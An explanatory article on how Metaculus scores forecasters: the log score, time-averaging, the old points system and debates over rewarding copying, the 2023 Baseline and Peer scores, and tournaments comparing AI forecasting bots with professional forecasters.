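# How Metaculus scores forecasters: points, Baseline and Peer scores, leaderboards and medals

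## How a forecast is graded: the log score and averaging over time

Metaculus is a website where people publish probabilities for future events and receive a score once the outcome is known. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started it. It resembles a prediction market, but users state probabilities directly instead of trading, and they can change them as often as they like until the question closes. A binary question resolves Yes or No and takes a single probability. A multiple-choice question takes a probability for each option. A continuous question takes a probability distribution over a range of numbers or dates. If staff cannot establish what happened, or if an assumption behind the question fails, they void the question and nobody gets a score.

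Metaculus computes the Community Prediction on a question as a median of its users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. It is usually better than most of the individual forecasts that go into it, which makes it useful to readers but also tempting to copy. Metaculus hides it for a while after a question opens, which is called the hidden period. The general reason, according to the Metaculus FAQ, is to keep the first few forecasts from anchoring later ones. In prize tournaments, the hidden period is also meant to prevent users from profiting by copying. Metaculus (2022) calculated that a simple bot copying the Community Prediction would have finished first in the Trade Signal Tournament and taken around 15% of the prize pool while contributing nothing. Metaculus added a hidden period to tournament scoring in November 2021 to prevent this.

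In November 2023, Metaculus replaced points, its original headline measure, with the Baseline and Peer scores. All three use a logarithm to grade the forecast at each moment, then average those grades over the question's lifetime to produce one number.

### Proper scoring rules and the log score

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. One simple rule that isn't proper gives forecasters the probability they assigned to whatever happened, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 after a Yes and 0.2 after a No. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* tests this naive rule on the question of whether a fair die will come up six, which has a probability of about 17%. A forecaster who states 17% scores 0.83 on five of the faces and 0.17 on the sixth, for an average of 0.72. One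 who states 5% averages 0.80. Stating 0% would do better still, so the naive rule rewards forecasters for rounding their probabilities to 0% or 100%.

The log score does not have this problem. It is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

log score = ln(P(outcome))

A forecast of 100% on the right outcome scores 0, and anything less scores below 0. On the die question, the true probability of about 17% now averages −0.45, while 5% averages −0.54 and 30% also does worse than 17%. In general, someone who believes the probability is q and states p expects a score of q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope of that expression in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q, where the expected score is highest.

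At extreme probabilities, the log score penalizes a wrong forecast much more than it rewards a right one. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't, so it takes roughly 250 successes to offset one failure. A forecast of 0% on something that then happened would score minus infinity. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on binary questions.

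Many forecasting projects use the Brier score, which is also proper. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), so lower numbers are better. Metaculus says it chose the log score because it most wants to forecast consequential, improbable events, where the log score is more sensitive. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. That difference matters a good deal to anyone who needs to know whether a disaster is a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-thousand risk. But with the log score, a single confident miss can outweigh a long run of sensible forecasts, so we can learn little from scores on individual questions.

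Continuous questions need an adjustment, because any exact value on a continuous scale has probability zero. Metaculus takes the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the value that came up:

log score = ln(pdf(outcome))

Here pdf stands for probability density function, the forecaster's curve. Its height can exceed 1, so this version of the log score can be positive. Metaculus limits extreme scores by adding a uniform layer of height 0.01 under every curve and capping the height at about 35. If the outcome falls outside the question's range, Metaculus scores the forecast as a binary question, using the total probability the forecaster placed on that side of the range.

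The score depends only on the height of the forecast curve at the outcome. In a GDP example from Metaculus's 2022 post on tournament scoring, the outcome was 2, and two forecasters had centred their curves on 1.4 and 2.4. The second forecaster's central guess was closer but got the worse score, because the curve was so narrow that its height at 2 was only 0.09, against 0.18 for the first. Other scoring rules use the whole curve and give credit for near misses. Metaculus surveyed its users, found opinion fairly evenly split, and kept its existing rule.

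### Averaging over the life of a question

Forecasters can update their forecasts while a question is open, and Metaculus counts each forecast in proportion to how long it stood. It adopted this method in October 2016. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) presented it as a way to reward people for being right early and for as long as possible, rather than for "sneaking in with a prediction at the end". The announcement also acknowledged the drawback that a last-minute forecast would have very little effect.

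The FAQ's example uses the Baseline score, a rescaled log score on which a forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns +100. In it, a binary question is open for five days and resolves Yes. The forecaster joins on the second day.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing forecast | none | 40% | 70% | 70% | 80% | |
| Baseline score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 | +27 |

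The forecaster made no change on day 4, so the 70% forecast from the day before continued to be scored. Day 1 counts as 0 in the average because the forecaster had not yet made a forecast, so anyone who expects to score above 0 has a reason to start early. The real calculation uses exact timestamps instead of whole days.

Metaculus also tracks coverage, the share of a question's scheduled lifetime during which a forecaster had an active forecast. In the example it is 80%. Users can withdraw a forecast at any time, which lowers their coverage. They then earn 0 until they forecast again, but they keep what they earned before. By June 2025 Metaculus also had a form of automatic withdrawal.

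### When the answer comes early

Some questions can resolve ahead of schedule. For example, "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve Yes as soon as somebody new lands, but it can resolve No only at the deadline. Metaculus assigns a score of 0 to the time between the early resolution and the scheduled close, and includes that time in the average. This annoys people, because a forecaster who said 95% from the start may get a tiny score if the question resolves Yes after a month.

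Without those zeros, the averaged score would no longer be proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of Alex, an employee who wonders whether they will lose their job this year. Alex has a 20% chance of failing a performance review this week and losing the job immediately. If they pass, they still have a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. An honest forecaster states 24% this week (20% plus 5% of the remaining 80%) and then 5% for the other 51 weeks, while a dishonest one states 99% this week and 5% afterwards.

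Suppose first that the average stops when the question resolves. If Alex fails the review, the question lasts only this week, so the dishonest forecast of 99% scores +99 and the honest 24% scores −106. If Alex passes, this week is only one of 52, and the 99% forecast barely lowers the total. Over all possible outcomes, the expected score is +68 for the dishonest strategy and +36 for the honest one.

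Now suppose the remaining 51 weeks count as zeros. The first week has a weight of 1/52 whatever happens, so the dishonest forecaster's +99 shrinks to +2. The expected score is now +56 for an honest forecaster and +48 for a dishonest one. In effect, the site treats each week, or each second, as a separate question and fixes the weights before anyone knows the answer.

For the same reason, Metaculus usually does not move a closing date back after the event. It makes an exception when the timing of the event is unknown and unrelated to the outcome.

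Not every platform handled this correctly. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, analysed the rule then in use on Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, which averaged Brier scores only up to the moment a question resolved. Imagine a year-long question that has a 10% chance of resolving Yes after two weeks and will otherwise resolve No at the end of the year. A forecaster states p for the first two weeks and 0% after that. In the Yes case those two weeks make up the whole average, and in the No case they make up 2/52 of it. The expected Brier score is therefore

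0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

Lower is better, and the minimum lies at p ≈ 0.74. So a forecaster who believes 10% does best by stating 74%, and the gain is not small: the expected penalty falls from about 0.081 to about 0.026. The distortion grows as the early window shrinks. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, the best statement is about 88%. (The paper prints 99.86% for this case, but that appears to be an arithmetic slip, since its own formula gives the lower number.)

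It is less clear whether anyone exploited this. Sempere and Lawsen point to one question, about the Thai prime minister leaving office, on which the crowd's forecasts started out too high, as the flawed rule would encourage. They doubt that forecasters did this on purpose. Good Judgment told them that it already knew of the flaw and had raised it during a forecasting programme run by a US intelligence research agency, where the other participants voted to keep the rule. The platform for Good Judgment's own selected forecasters used a proper rule. For the public site, Sempere and Lawsen proposed weighting each stretch of time by its share of the question's scheduled lifetime, as Metaculus already did.

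### Forecasters who do not come back

When critics attacked Metaculus's scoring in a dispute covered by *Mantic Monday*, a column on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, everyone agreed that the rule was proper. A commenter on the blog raised what they considered a much bigger objection. Suppose careful research puts the chance of COVID deaths passing some threshold this month at 50%, and this is exactly right. Halfway through the month, it becomes obvious that deaths will pass it. A forecaster who doesn't return to the site keeps a 50% forecast for the remaining two weeks and ends with a Baseline score of 0. Another who also started at 50% but moved to 99% at the midpoint gets about +49. The second forecaster scores higher because they had more free time to update, although both had equally good judgement at the start.

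In its account of the 2023 scoring changes, Metaculus acknowledges that users who forget to update may score badly because they lacked time rather than judgement. But the site exists to tell the public what is likely now, and time-averaging gives people a reason to keep their forecasts current. Stale forecasts do harm because they feed into the Community Prediction. Another commenter in the same thread described how forecasters who never return can hold the median down after news has made a Yes almost certain. Metaculus has a button for confirming an old forecast at its existing value. Metaculus' *now you can reaffirm your predictions* explains that pressing it doesn't help the user's own score but should improve the aggregate, which gives recent forecasts more weight.

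This is a reasonable answer to what the site should reward, but it does not fully resolve the complaint, because the guarantee of honesty depends on forecasters coming back. In the example of Alex's job, suppose Alex forecasts once and never returns. With the zeros in place, a forecast of 24% left all year has an expected score of about +41, while a forecast of 5% has an expected score of about +56. An early Yes earns almost nothing either way, so a forecaster who does not plan to return scores better on average by ignoring that possibility and giving a number far below what they believe. The rule is therefore proper for someone who can revise at every moment, but not for someone who forecasts once on a question that may end early.

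A spot score instead grades only the forecast standing at one set time, by default when Metaculus reveals the Community Prediction, using the same mathematics as the ordinary score. Coverage is then 100% for anyone with a forecast standing at that time and 0% for everyone else. In the same account of the 2023 changes, Metaculus raised the possibility of a leaderboard based on spot scores, and of a variant that would grade everyone when 10% of a question's lifetime had passed. Either would test forecasters' judgement well before the answer was known, without requiring them to follow the news for a year.

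Spot scoring has since been used in contests where everyone forecasts at about the same time. Metaculus (2024) used it for a tournament between AI forecasting bots. Each of the more than 300 binary questions stayed open for 24 hours, and only a bot's last forecast counted. Metaculus has also relied mainly on spot scores and head-to-head scores to compare bots with professional forecasters. The contest announced in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) ranks entrants and divides $10,000 based on their forecasts as of 17 January. Entrants can keep updating for the rest of the year, but those later forecasts affect only Metaculus's general leaderboards.

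## Metaculus points and the charge that they rewarded activity

Until November 2023, Metaculus ranked its users mainly by Metaculus points, a running total of what they had gained and lost on resolved questions. Metaculus's old scoring page lists four aims for the system. The scoring rule should be proper. The community as a whole should gain only when it leans towards the right answer. The payoff should depend on what everyone else thinks, so that being right earns a lone dissenter a lot but earns someone who agrees with a strong consensus only a little. Finally, one wild forecast should not change everyone else's score much.

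A log score against a fixed standard meets the first two aims but, unlike a bet against the other forecasters, does not account for the crowd's forecasts. Metaculus added the results of the two, which is safe because the sum of two proper scoring rules is also proper.

### The formula

According to the *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, a forecast on a binary question with N forecasters earned, at any given moment,

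points = a(N) × L + b(N) × B

L is the log score measured against a forecast of 50%. It equals log₂(p/0.5) after a Yes and log₂((1 − p)/0.5) after a No, where p is the stated probability of Yes. A forecast of 50% therefore gets 0, and certainty in the right answer gets 1. B is the result of a bet against every other forecaster on the question. The weights a and b depend only on the number of forecasters:

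a(N) = 45 + 15 log₂(1 + N/30)

b(N) = 30 log₂(1 + N/30)

| Forecasters (N) | Weight on L (a) | Weight on the bet (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 90 | 75 | 60 |
| 210 | 90 | 90 |

Metaculus therefore scored the first few forecasters on a question almost entirely against the 50% standard. As more people joined, the question became worth more points, and a growing share of them came from the bet.

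Until May 2022, Metaculus awarded a 50% bonus when a question closed, on top of the time-averaged score. It then dropped the bonus and multiplied all points by 1.5 to make up for it.

Suppose Ben has forecast 20%. Anyone who forecasts more than 20% automatically bets on Yes against Ben at the odds his forecast implies, winning 0.8 if the answer is Yes and losing 0.2 if it is No. Anyone who forecasts less than 20% bets on No, winning 0.2 if the answer is No and losing 0.8 if it is Yes. Metaculus calls this the "constant pool" bet because the possible win and the possible loss always add up to 1. B is a forecaster's average result against all the other forecasters, multiplied by a constant.

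Betting on Yes at Ben's odds is worthwhile only for someone who believes the chance is above 20%. A forecaster who states an honest probability therefore gets the side of each bet that they expect to profit from, whatever the others have said. The bet also rewards dissent, as intended. Against a crowd at 90%, someone with a lower forecast risks 0.1 to win 0.9, while someone who agrees exactly with the crowd wins nothing.

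Metaculus's pages give different accounts of which bet it used. According to the old scoring page, the site used a "sqrt gain" version, in which a winning bet on Yes against Ben would earn the square root of 0.8. According to the FAQ, it used the constant pool version and fitted a smooth curve to the crowd's forecasts to save computing time. The examples below follow the FAQ, which is probably more reliable because Metaculus has marked the scoring page as out of date. The choice makes little difference to the argument, because both versions base their odds on the other forecaster's probability.

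### How a forecast could gain points whatever happened

Suppose half of the other forecasters say 20%, the other half say 80%, and a newcomer says 50%. L is 0 on either outcome, so only the bet affects the newcomer's points.

| | If Yes | If No |
|---|---|---|
| Bet against those at 20% | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Bet against those at 80% | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Average | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The newcomer gains 0.3 either way. B in the FAQ ranges from −2 to 2, twice the range of the plain bet, so the 0.3 presumably counted as 0.6. With 90 forecasters, the newcomer would get 36 points, or slightly fewer with the fitted curve, for a forecast that doesn't indicate which answer is likelier.

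These points come from the way the bets set their odds. When one forecaster says 20% and another says 80%, each bets against the other at the odds the other considers fair. If the answer is Yes, the second forecaster wins 0.8 and the first loses 0.2. If it is No, the results are reversed. Either way, the pair gains 0.6 in total, which is the gap between their forecasts. In an ordinary wager the loser would cover the winner's whole gain, but here Metaculus created the extra points. As a result, someone who forecasts the median of the crowd gains the average distance between the other forecasts and that median on either outcome, and this guaranteed gain grows as the crowd disagrees more.

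If everyone agrees, the bet yields no points and a copied forecast's score depends on L. When 90 forecasters all say 80%, copying them earns 51 points if the question resolves Yes and loses 99 if it resolves No. The average gain is 21 points if 80% is the right probability. So copying also gained points on average when the crowd was confident, as long as its probability was roughly right.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave figures for a question open in early 2021, when the Community Prediction was 45%. Entering 45% would earn about 1 point on a Yes and 29 on a No. Entering 50% would earn 13 on one outcome and 18 on the other, and since L is 0 at 50%, all of those points would come from the bet. Both forecasts would earn points on either outcome, but a forecast of 99% would lose 351 points on a No, and a forecast of 1% would lose 353 on a Yes.

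### Whether copying could win a high rank

Users could collect points this way on any number of questions. In November 2020, Sempere observed in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* that forecasters generally lost points only when they were both wrong and very confident. The way to climb the leaderboard was therefore to forecast on as many questions as possible, and someone who entered the community median on every question "with no thought" could reach the top 100 within a few months.

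Sempere and Lawsen repeated this estimate in their 2021 paper. It was the opinion of one of them, a top-50 forecaster, and they did not simulate it. But they also checked the track records of leading users and found that at least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the Community Prediction. They were not very worried about deliberate copying, because anyone playing for personal satisfaction would soon get bored of it. They thought newcomers who started from the median and adjusted it slightly might even improve the aggregate, and would get a lot of practice.

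Commenters argued about this more sharply under Mowshowitz (2021), *Covid 2/11: As Expected*, one of a series of weekly posts about the pandemic. A commenter from Metaculus wrote that copying would not earn very much, because on questions with many forecasters more of the score came from the bet. Another replied that this was backwards, because the bet produced the guaranteed points. The formula supports the reply, since both weights rise with the number of forecasters. If a crowd stays equally divided while it grows from 90 to 210, the guaranteed points rise from 36 to 54.

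In the same thread, a user named Davidmanheim said that copying wouldn't get anyone close to the top ranks. The forecaster elifland offered their own record as a counterexample. They ranked fifth on questions resolved in the previous three months, which they attributed to forecasting on almost all of them. On a first sample of 39 questions, their average log score was slightly worse than the community's on binary questions and about the same on continuous ones. They then found that on a larger sample of 194 questions, graded at the time of resolution, they had done a little better than the community on both kinds. They acknowledged in *Covid 2/11: As Expected* that this weakened their case substantially, but still guessed that a bot copying the Community Prediction every day would make the top ten.

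This evidence is suggestive at best. The Community Prediction beats most individuals, so a person who slightly outperforms it is a good forecaster, and fifth place isn't absurd. The commenter who supplied the figures for the 45% question also noted that the users with the most points averaged much more than the 15 or so points per question that copying usually earned. Another commenter in the Mowshowitz thread proposed testing this with an official account that always entered the Community Prediction, without counting towards it, to show where it ranked. Nobody in the exchange knew what that rank would be. A diligent copier could probably have ranked high, but there is little sign that the actual leaders got there by copying.

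A running total also favours whoever has been around longest. A newcomer who was more accurate than everyone else would still need a very long time to catch up. Davidmanheim, who otherwise defended points, thought this made the leaderboard misleading and preferred to see points as a reward for useful work. Metaculus had leaderboards restricted to recent questions, which helped newcomers. But forecasting on everything was still an advantage there, since elifland's fifth place was also on recent questions.

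### Whether research was worth the effort

Mowshowitz had joined Metaculus because he thought its forecast of about 90% that US regulators would soon authorize the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was far too low. After seeing the points on offer for this question and another one, he wrote that "the points don't matter" and that he was probably done with the site. The blogger Ross Rheingans-Yoo wrote about the same problem at more length. Scott Alexander summarized their objection in Astral Codex Ten: the rule gave people the right incentive about which probability to enter, but the wrong one about whether to forecast and how much effort to put in. Metaculus gave people a reason to forecast even when they had nothing to add. Such people have a reason to stay out of PredictIt, a real-money prediction market, because traders there profit only if they know something the current price doesn't reflect.

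Suppose an hour of research on the 45% question reveals that the true chance is 75%. Entering 75% would earn 37 points on average, and leaving the forecast at 45% would earn 8, so the research would add 29 points. Copying the crowd on two more questions like this one would take a few seconds and earn about 33 points, assuming the crowd is right about those. Someone who wanted to maximize their total in limited time would not do the research.

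Alexander overstated one part of this when he wrote that a person who picked random numbers on a thousand questions would beat someone who researched a single question carefully. A number drawn at random between 1% and 99% has an average L of about −0.39. That loses 29 points on a question with 90 forecasters, and the bet usually would not make up for it. Low-effort forecasting gained points only through copying, which Alexander himself identified as the best strategy for a spammer.

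### The case for rewarding participation

Aguirre (2021) responded to the discussion in *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule*, which describes the rule's benefits and shortcomings. Aguirre's main argument, according to Alexander, was that Metaculus becomes more useful as people make more forecasts, and that a slightly positive-sum rule, under which the average forecast gains points, encourages them to do so. Forecasters still earn far more points by being right, so they also have a reason to try to be accurate.

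Linch Zhang, a frequent Metaculus forecaster, defended this choice in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. Zhang argued that the site exists mainly to gather accurate information and present it to readers, and that ranking individuals efficiently is a separate, partly conflicting goal. In Zhang's view, critics could reasonably say that Metaculus had struck the wrong balance, but they were writing as if no trade-off existed. Zhang also thought that the usual problem with forecasting is that people don't make forecasts at all, so it made sense to reward them for making some. Davidmanheim added that even a copied forecast carries some information, because it shows that the person who entered it has no private reason to disagree.

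Mowshowitz was not persuaded. He asked whether more low-effort forecasts were really better than fewer careful ones, and pointed out that the best way to match the crowd is to wait until everyone else has forecast. It is also unclear how much the points attracted people, and neither side produced data on this. One commenter mentioned PredictionBook, an older site that had an active community even though it showed only users' Brier scores, and attributed Metaculus's greater activity to its well-chosen questions.

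A positive-sum rule may attract forecasters, but it doesn't have to reward them for copying. A commenter on Alexander's post suggested a subsidized automated market maker, a program that trades with anyone and is funded to lose money on average. The best-known design pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast, so repeating the existing number earns nothing, but the total payout can still be positive. Metaculus would then have lost the copied forecasts that Davidmanheim valued. Whether that would have been harmful depends on how those forecasts affect the aggregate.

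Copying the median doesn't change it at the time. Alexander found this reassuring, although he noted that a thousand identical forecasts make the crowd look more certain than it is, and said Metaculus was working on the problem. The copies cause trouble later if the copiers don't update them. If 60 out of 100 forecasters have copied a median of 36% and don't come back, while the other 40 move to 95%, an unweighted median remains at 36%. Giving recent forecasts extra weight helps, but the weight must be enough to offset the copiers' greater numbers. Sempere and Lawsen call such an aggregate "sticky" and point out that people lazy enough to copy the median on many questions for a few extra points are also unlikely to update often.

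Davidmanheim replied to a similar worry by saying that low-quality forecasts had little effect on the Metaculus Prediction, a second aggregate that gave more weight to users with a good record. This is a good answer for that aggregate, but Metaculus hid it by default, and users had to spend an on-site currency to see it. Most visitors saw the Community Prediction instead, which did not give more weight to users with a good record.

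### What the total could tell a reader

The rule was proper on each question, but the critics were right about effort and right that the total was a poor measure of skill. A user who earned 16 points on each of 1,000 questions by copying would have 16,000 points. One who earned 37 on each of 100 questions through research would have only 3,700, so anyone comparing the totals would wrongly trust the first user more.

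Dividing by the number of questions would fix this example. Some users had already compiled such a ranking, and one of them reported being 36th with an average of 31.5 points per question. They thought it needed a correction for people who had been lucky on a handful of questions. But an average gives people a reason to skip questions. The user with 31.5 could expect to lower their average by answering any question on which they expected to earn less, even if their forecast would have been useful. Sempere and Lawsen similarly prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 can expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly.

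Metaculus replied under Alexander's post with the more general point that no single number measures forecasting skill, and said it was planning leaderboards with more ways to compare people. It kept points as the main score for more than two more years. When it replaced them, Metaculus described them as roughly a mix of a Baseline score and a Peer score, with extra weights for the number of forecasters, and admitted that this had made them "much harder to understand, use, and interpret".

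## Baseline and Peer scores: what replaced points in 2023

In November 2023, Metaculus replaced points with two scores. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, and the Peer score compares it with the other forecasts on the same question. Metaculus wanted the new scores to be as simple as possible while remaining proper. Both are rescaled log scores, averaged over a question's lifetime as before. One leaderboard adds up a user's Baseline scores, so people who forecast on everything can do well. Another averages their Peer scores, so people who research a few questions can also do well.

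The change also began to phase out the Relative score, which Metaculus had used in tournaments:

Relative score = log₂(p) − log₂(m)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and m is the median probability the others gave it. A forecaster who said 80% when the median was 60% scored +0.42 if the event happened. Matching the median scored 0, and most forecasters were below zero because the Community Prediction is very hard to beat. According to Metaculus, many found this demoralizing, and it put people off entering tournaments. Relative scores also made it awkward to improve the Community Prediction, since a better one would have lowered everyone's scores.

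### The Baseline score

On a binary question, the formula is

Baseline score = 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2

Subtracting ln 0.5 gives a forecast of 50% a score of 0, and dividing by ln 2 gives certainty in the right answer a score of 100. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the answer is Yes and −132 if it is No. Someone who believes the probability of Yes is 80% can therefore expect a score of +28 by forecasting 80%. Exaggerating to 90% would reduce that to +21, and exaggerating to 99% would reduce it to −34.

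Chance on a multiple-choice question with N options means giving each option a probability of 1/N:

Baseline score = 100 × (ln p − ln(1/N)) / ln N

On a continuous question, it means a flat curve across the range:

Baseline score = 100 × (ln pdf(outcome) − ln b) / 2

The height of the flat curve, b, is 1 if the outcome has to fall inside the range. The flat forecast assigns 5% to outcomes beyond each open end, so b is 0.95 if one end of the range is open and 0.9 if both are. Metaculus chose the divisor of 2 by trial, so that continuous questions would yield about the same average score as binary ones. A forecaster earns +100 if their curve is about 7.4 times as high as the flat one at the outcome.

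| | Binary | Multiple choice (8 options) | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible score | +99.9 | +99.9 | +183 |
| Worst possible score | −897 | −232 | −230 |
| Average up to November 2023 | +13 | no data | +13 |

The worst scores come from giving the right answer only 0.1%. That penalty is almost four times as large on a binary question as on one with eight options, because the eight-option formula compares the forecast with a lower baseline and divides by a larger number.

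A Baseline score also depends heavily on how predictable the question is. A forecaster who knows the exact probability can expect +71 if it is 95%, +28 if it is 80% and 0 if it is 50%. So a high score may mean only that the questions were easy. Metaculus accepted this because it wanted newcomers, and users who like to forecast on everything, to have a score they could reliably raise with time, effort and skill.

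### The Peer score

The Peer score corrects for difficulty by comparing forecasters who faced the same question. Metaculus credits Nuño Sempere with first suggesting the idea. If N other people have forecast,

Peer score = 100 × (1/N) × Σ (ln p − ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the i-th of them gave to the outcome. In words, it is 100 times the average difference between the forecaster's log score and everyone else's. An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, so an equivalent formula is

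Peer score = 100 × (ln p − ln GM)

where GM is the geometric mean of the others' probabilities, the N-th root of their product. Nothing a forecaster enters changes this mean, provided the others do not react to it. Subtracting it therefore has no effect on which forecast is best, and the score is proper on a single question.

On binary questions, Peer scores can range from −691 to +691. The limit of 691 is the gap between the log scores of a 99.9% forecast and a 0.1% forecast. (An older copy of the FAQ gave 996, which is the same gap in base-2 logarithms.) On continuous questions, the formula uses probability densities instead of probabilities, and Metaculus gives limits of −408 and +408. These are half of what the formula yields, so Metaculus presumably divides continuous Peer scores by 2, as it does continuous Baseline scores.

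Suppose three people forecast 90%, 60% and 30% on a binary question.

| Outcome | Forecast of 90% | Forecast of 60% | Forecast of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +75 | +14 | −90 |
| No | −167 | +41 | +125 |

Each row sums to zero, apart from rounding, because every difference between two forecasters raises one's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. The middle forecaster still scores above zero whatever the outcome.

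The middle forecaster has to beat the geometric means of the other two forecasters' probabilities. Those two gave Yes 90% and 30%, with a geometric mean of 52%, and No 10% and 70%, with a geometric mean of 26%. Because the two means add up to only 78%, the middle forecaster can beat both at once with any Yes forecast between 52% and 74%.

Points had a similar feature, since a forecaster in the middle of a divided crowd could earn them on either outcome. But Metaculus created those points, whereas a gain in Peer score is matched by other forecasters' losses, and everyone gets 0 if they all make the same forecast.

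### Why copying still pays

The Community Prediction is a median forecast, and it tends to have a positive Peer score because it usually sits in the middle. The average Peer score on any question is 0, but averaging everyone's scores gives a different result from scoring the average forecast. The median is usually higher than the geometric mean, and it is less noisy than most individual forecasts and updates more often. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* puts the Community Prediction's average Peer score at 14.8 and reports that it has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. By comparison, the median score for an individual forecast up to November 2023 was +2 on binary questions and +3 on continuous ones.

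This partly settles the old argument about how high a user could rank by copying the Community Prediction. A user who could match it at every moment would rank near the top, even on the measure designed to reward skill.

Sempere and Lawsen had proved something similar about a score built like the Peer score but from Brier scores. A forecaster who enters the mean of the others' forecasts does at least as well as one who doesn't forecast, whatever the outcome, and does better if the others disagree at all. The proof carries over to the log score, but not quite to the median. Copying the median is a good bet, but it can lose points when the majority is wrong. If the other forecasts are 10%, 10% and 90%, copying the median of 10% earns 73 points on a No but loses 73 on a Yes.

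Baseline totals are more vulnerable to copying, because matching a confident and roughly accurate crowd earns points even when everyone agrees. When Metaculus announced the new scores on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked whether people could get "endless baseline points" by entering the site's average on every question. Christian Williams of Metaculus conceded that someone who always copied the Community Prediction would get a high Baseline total. He said hidden periods reduced the problem somewhat and Metaculus was watching for it.

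The hidden period is a weak defence against copying on long questions. By default it lasts two or three days on most questions, so a copier who waits for it to end on a year-long question misses less than 1% of the scoring time. Williams also mentioned an accuracy measure that would leave out forecasts at or very near the Community Prediction. That would stop exact copying, but also give a forecaster who honestly agreed with the crowd a reason to move a few points away from it.

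### The score depends on who else takes part

Unlike a Baseline score, a Peer score depends on who else forecasts on the question, so a Peer score of +20 against careless opponents may reflect less skill than a Peer score of 0 against experts.

Sempere and Lawsen describe how someone could exploit this with fake accounts, in what is called a Sybil attack. Suppose the 60% forecaster above opens two extra accounts and enters 1% from one and 99% from the other. Their real account now scores +97 instead of +14 if the question resolves Yes, and +90 instead of +41 if it resolves No. One fake account takes a huge loss, but that doesn't matter to the forecaster. The attack also raises the scores of the other real forecasters on the question, so it works best on questions that few rivals have answered.

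Forecasters also have a reason to keep what they know to themselves, because a rival who reads a helpful comment and updates will raise the average that everyone else has to beat. Sempere and Lawsen suggest this may be why most forecasts on Good Judgment Open come with blank comments. They also give some reasons not to worry too much. Other users often point out flaws in weak reasoning, which helps the person who posted it, and a confident forecast from someone with a strong record can reveal that they know something even if they don't explain it.

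### Comparing AI systems with professional forecasters

The choice of opponents matters a good deal when Metaculus uses these scores to compare AI systems with people. Since 2024 it has run a series of tournaments, now called FutureEval, for bots that use language models to research questions and submit forecasts.

In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, each open to them for 90 minutes. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros and selects for their records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions and had three days for each. The Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus used spot scores, taken when each question closed.

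For the main comparison, Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten bots into one team forecast and did the same for the ten Pros. It then calculated what it calls a head-to-head score, which is the Peer score the bot team would get if the two teams were the only participants. On a binary question that resolves Yes, this is 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability), so a negative score means the Pros did better.

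| Round | Bot team's average head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to +2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to +6 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is an estimate based on the reported p-value of 0.935. On a binary question, a score of −20 means the Pros gave the right answer about 22% more probability than the bots did (for example, 61% instead of 50%). By spring 2026 the difference was about 1%. The bots have clearly improved since 2025. The last two rounds are too close to show which team is better, but they don't show that the teams are equal. In spring the Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins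 were by larger margins.

Metaculus also ranked individual bots and Pros on the 99 shared questions in spring. The best Pro averaged a spot Peer score of 25.3 (95% interval 18.9 to 31.7). The best bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.5 (14.4 to 26.5), and the lowest-ranked Pro averaged 18.6 (10.5 to 26.6). Pros took nine of the top ten places. In summer they took six of the ten, including the top four, according to Wilson.

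Metaculus also ranked the bots separately, partly to choose the bot team fairly. It picked the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer. Picking them on the questions both groups answered would have favoured bots that happened to be lucky there, and made the bot team look better than it was.

Scores from a bots-only ranking can't be compared directly with scores from a ranking that mixes bots and humans, because the opponents are different. GreeneiBot2 averaged 18.9 (15.2 to 22.6) in the bot tournament and the Community Prediction averaged 14.8 on the main site, but this doesn't show that GreeneiBot2 is the better forecaster. To compare language models, Metaculus narrowed the field further, to 65 of its own bots that used the same prompt. The best of these ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and averaged 11.3 (7.2 to 15.5) against the others.

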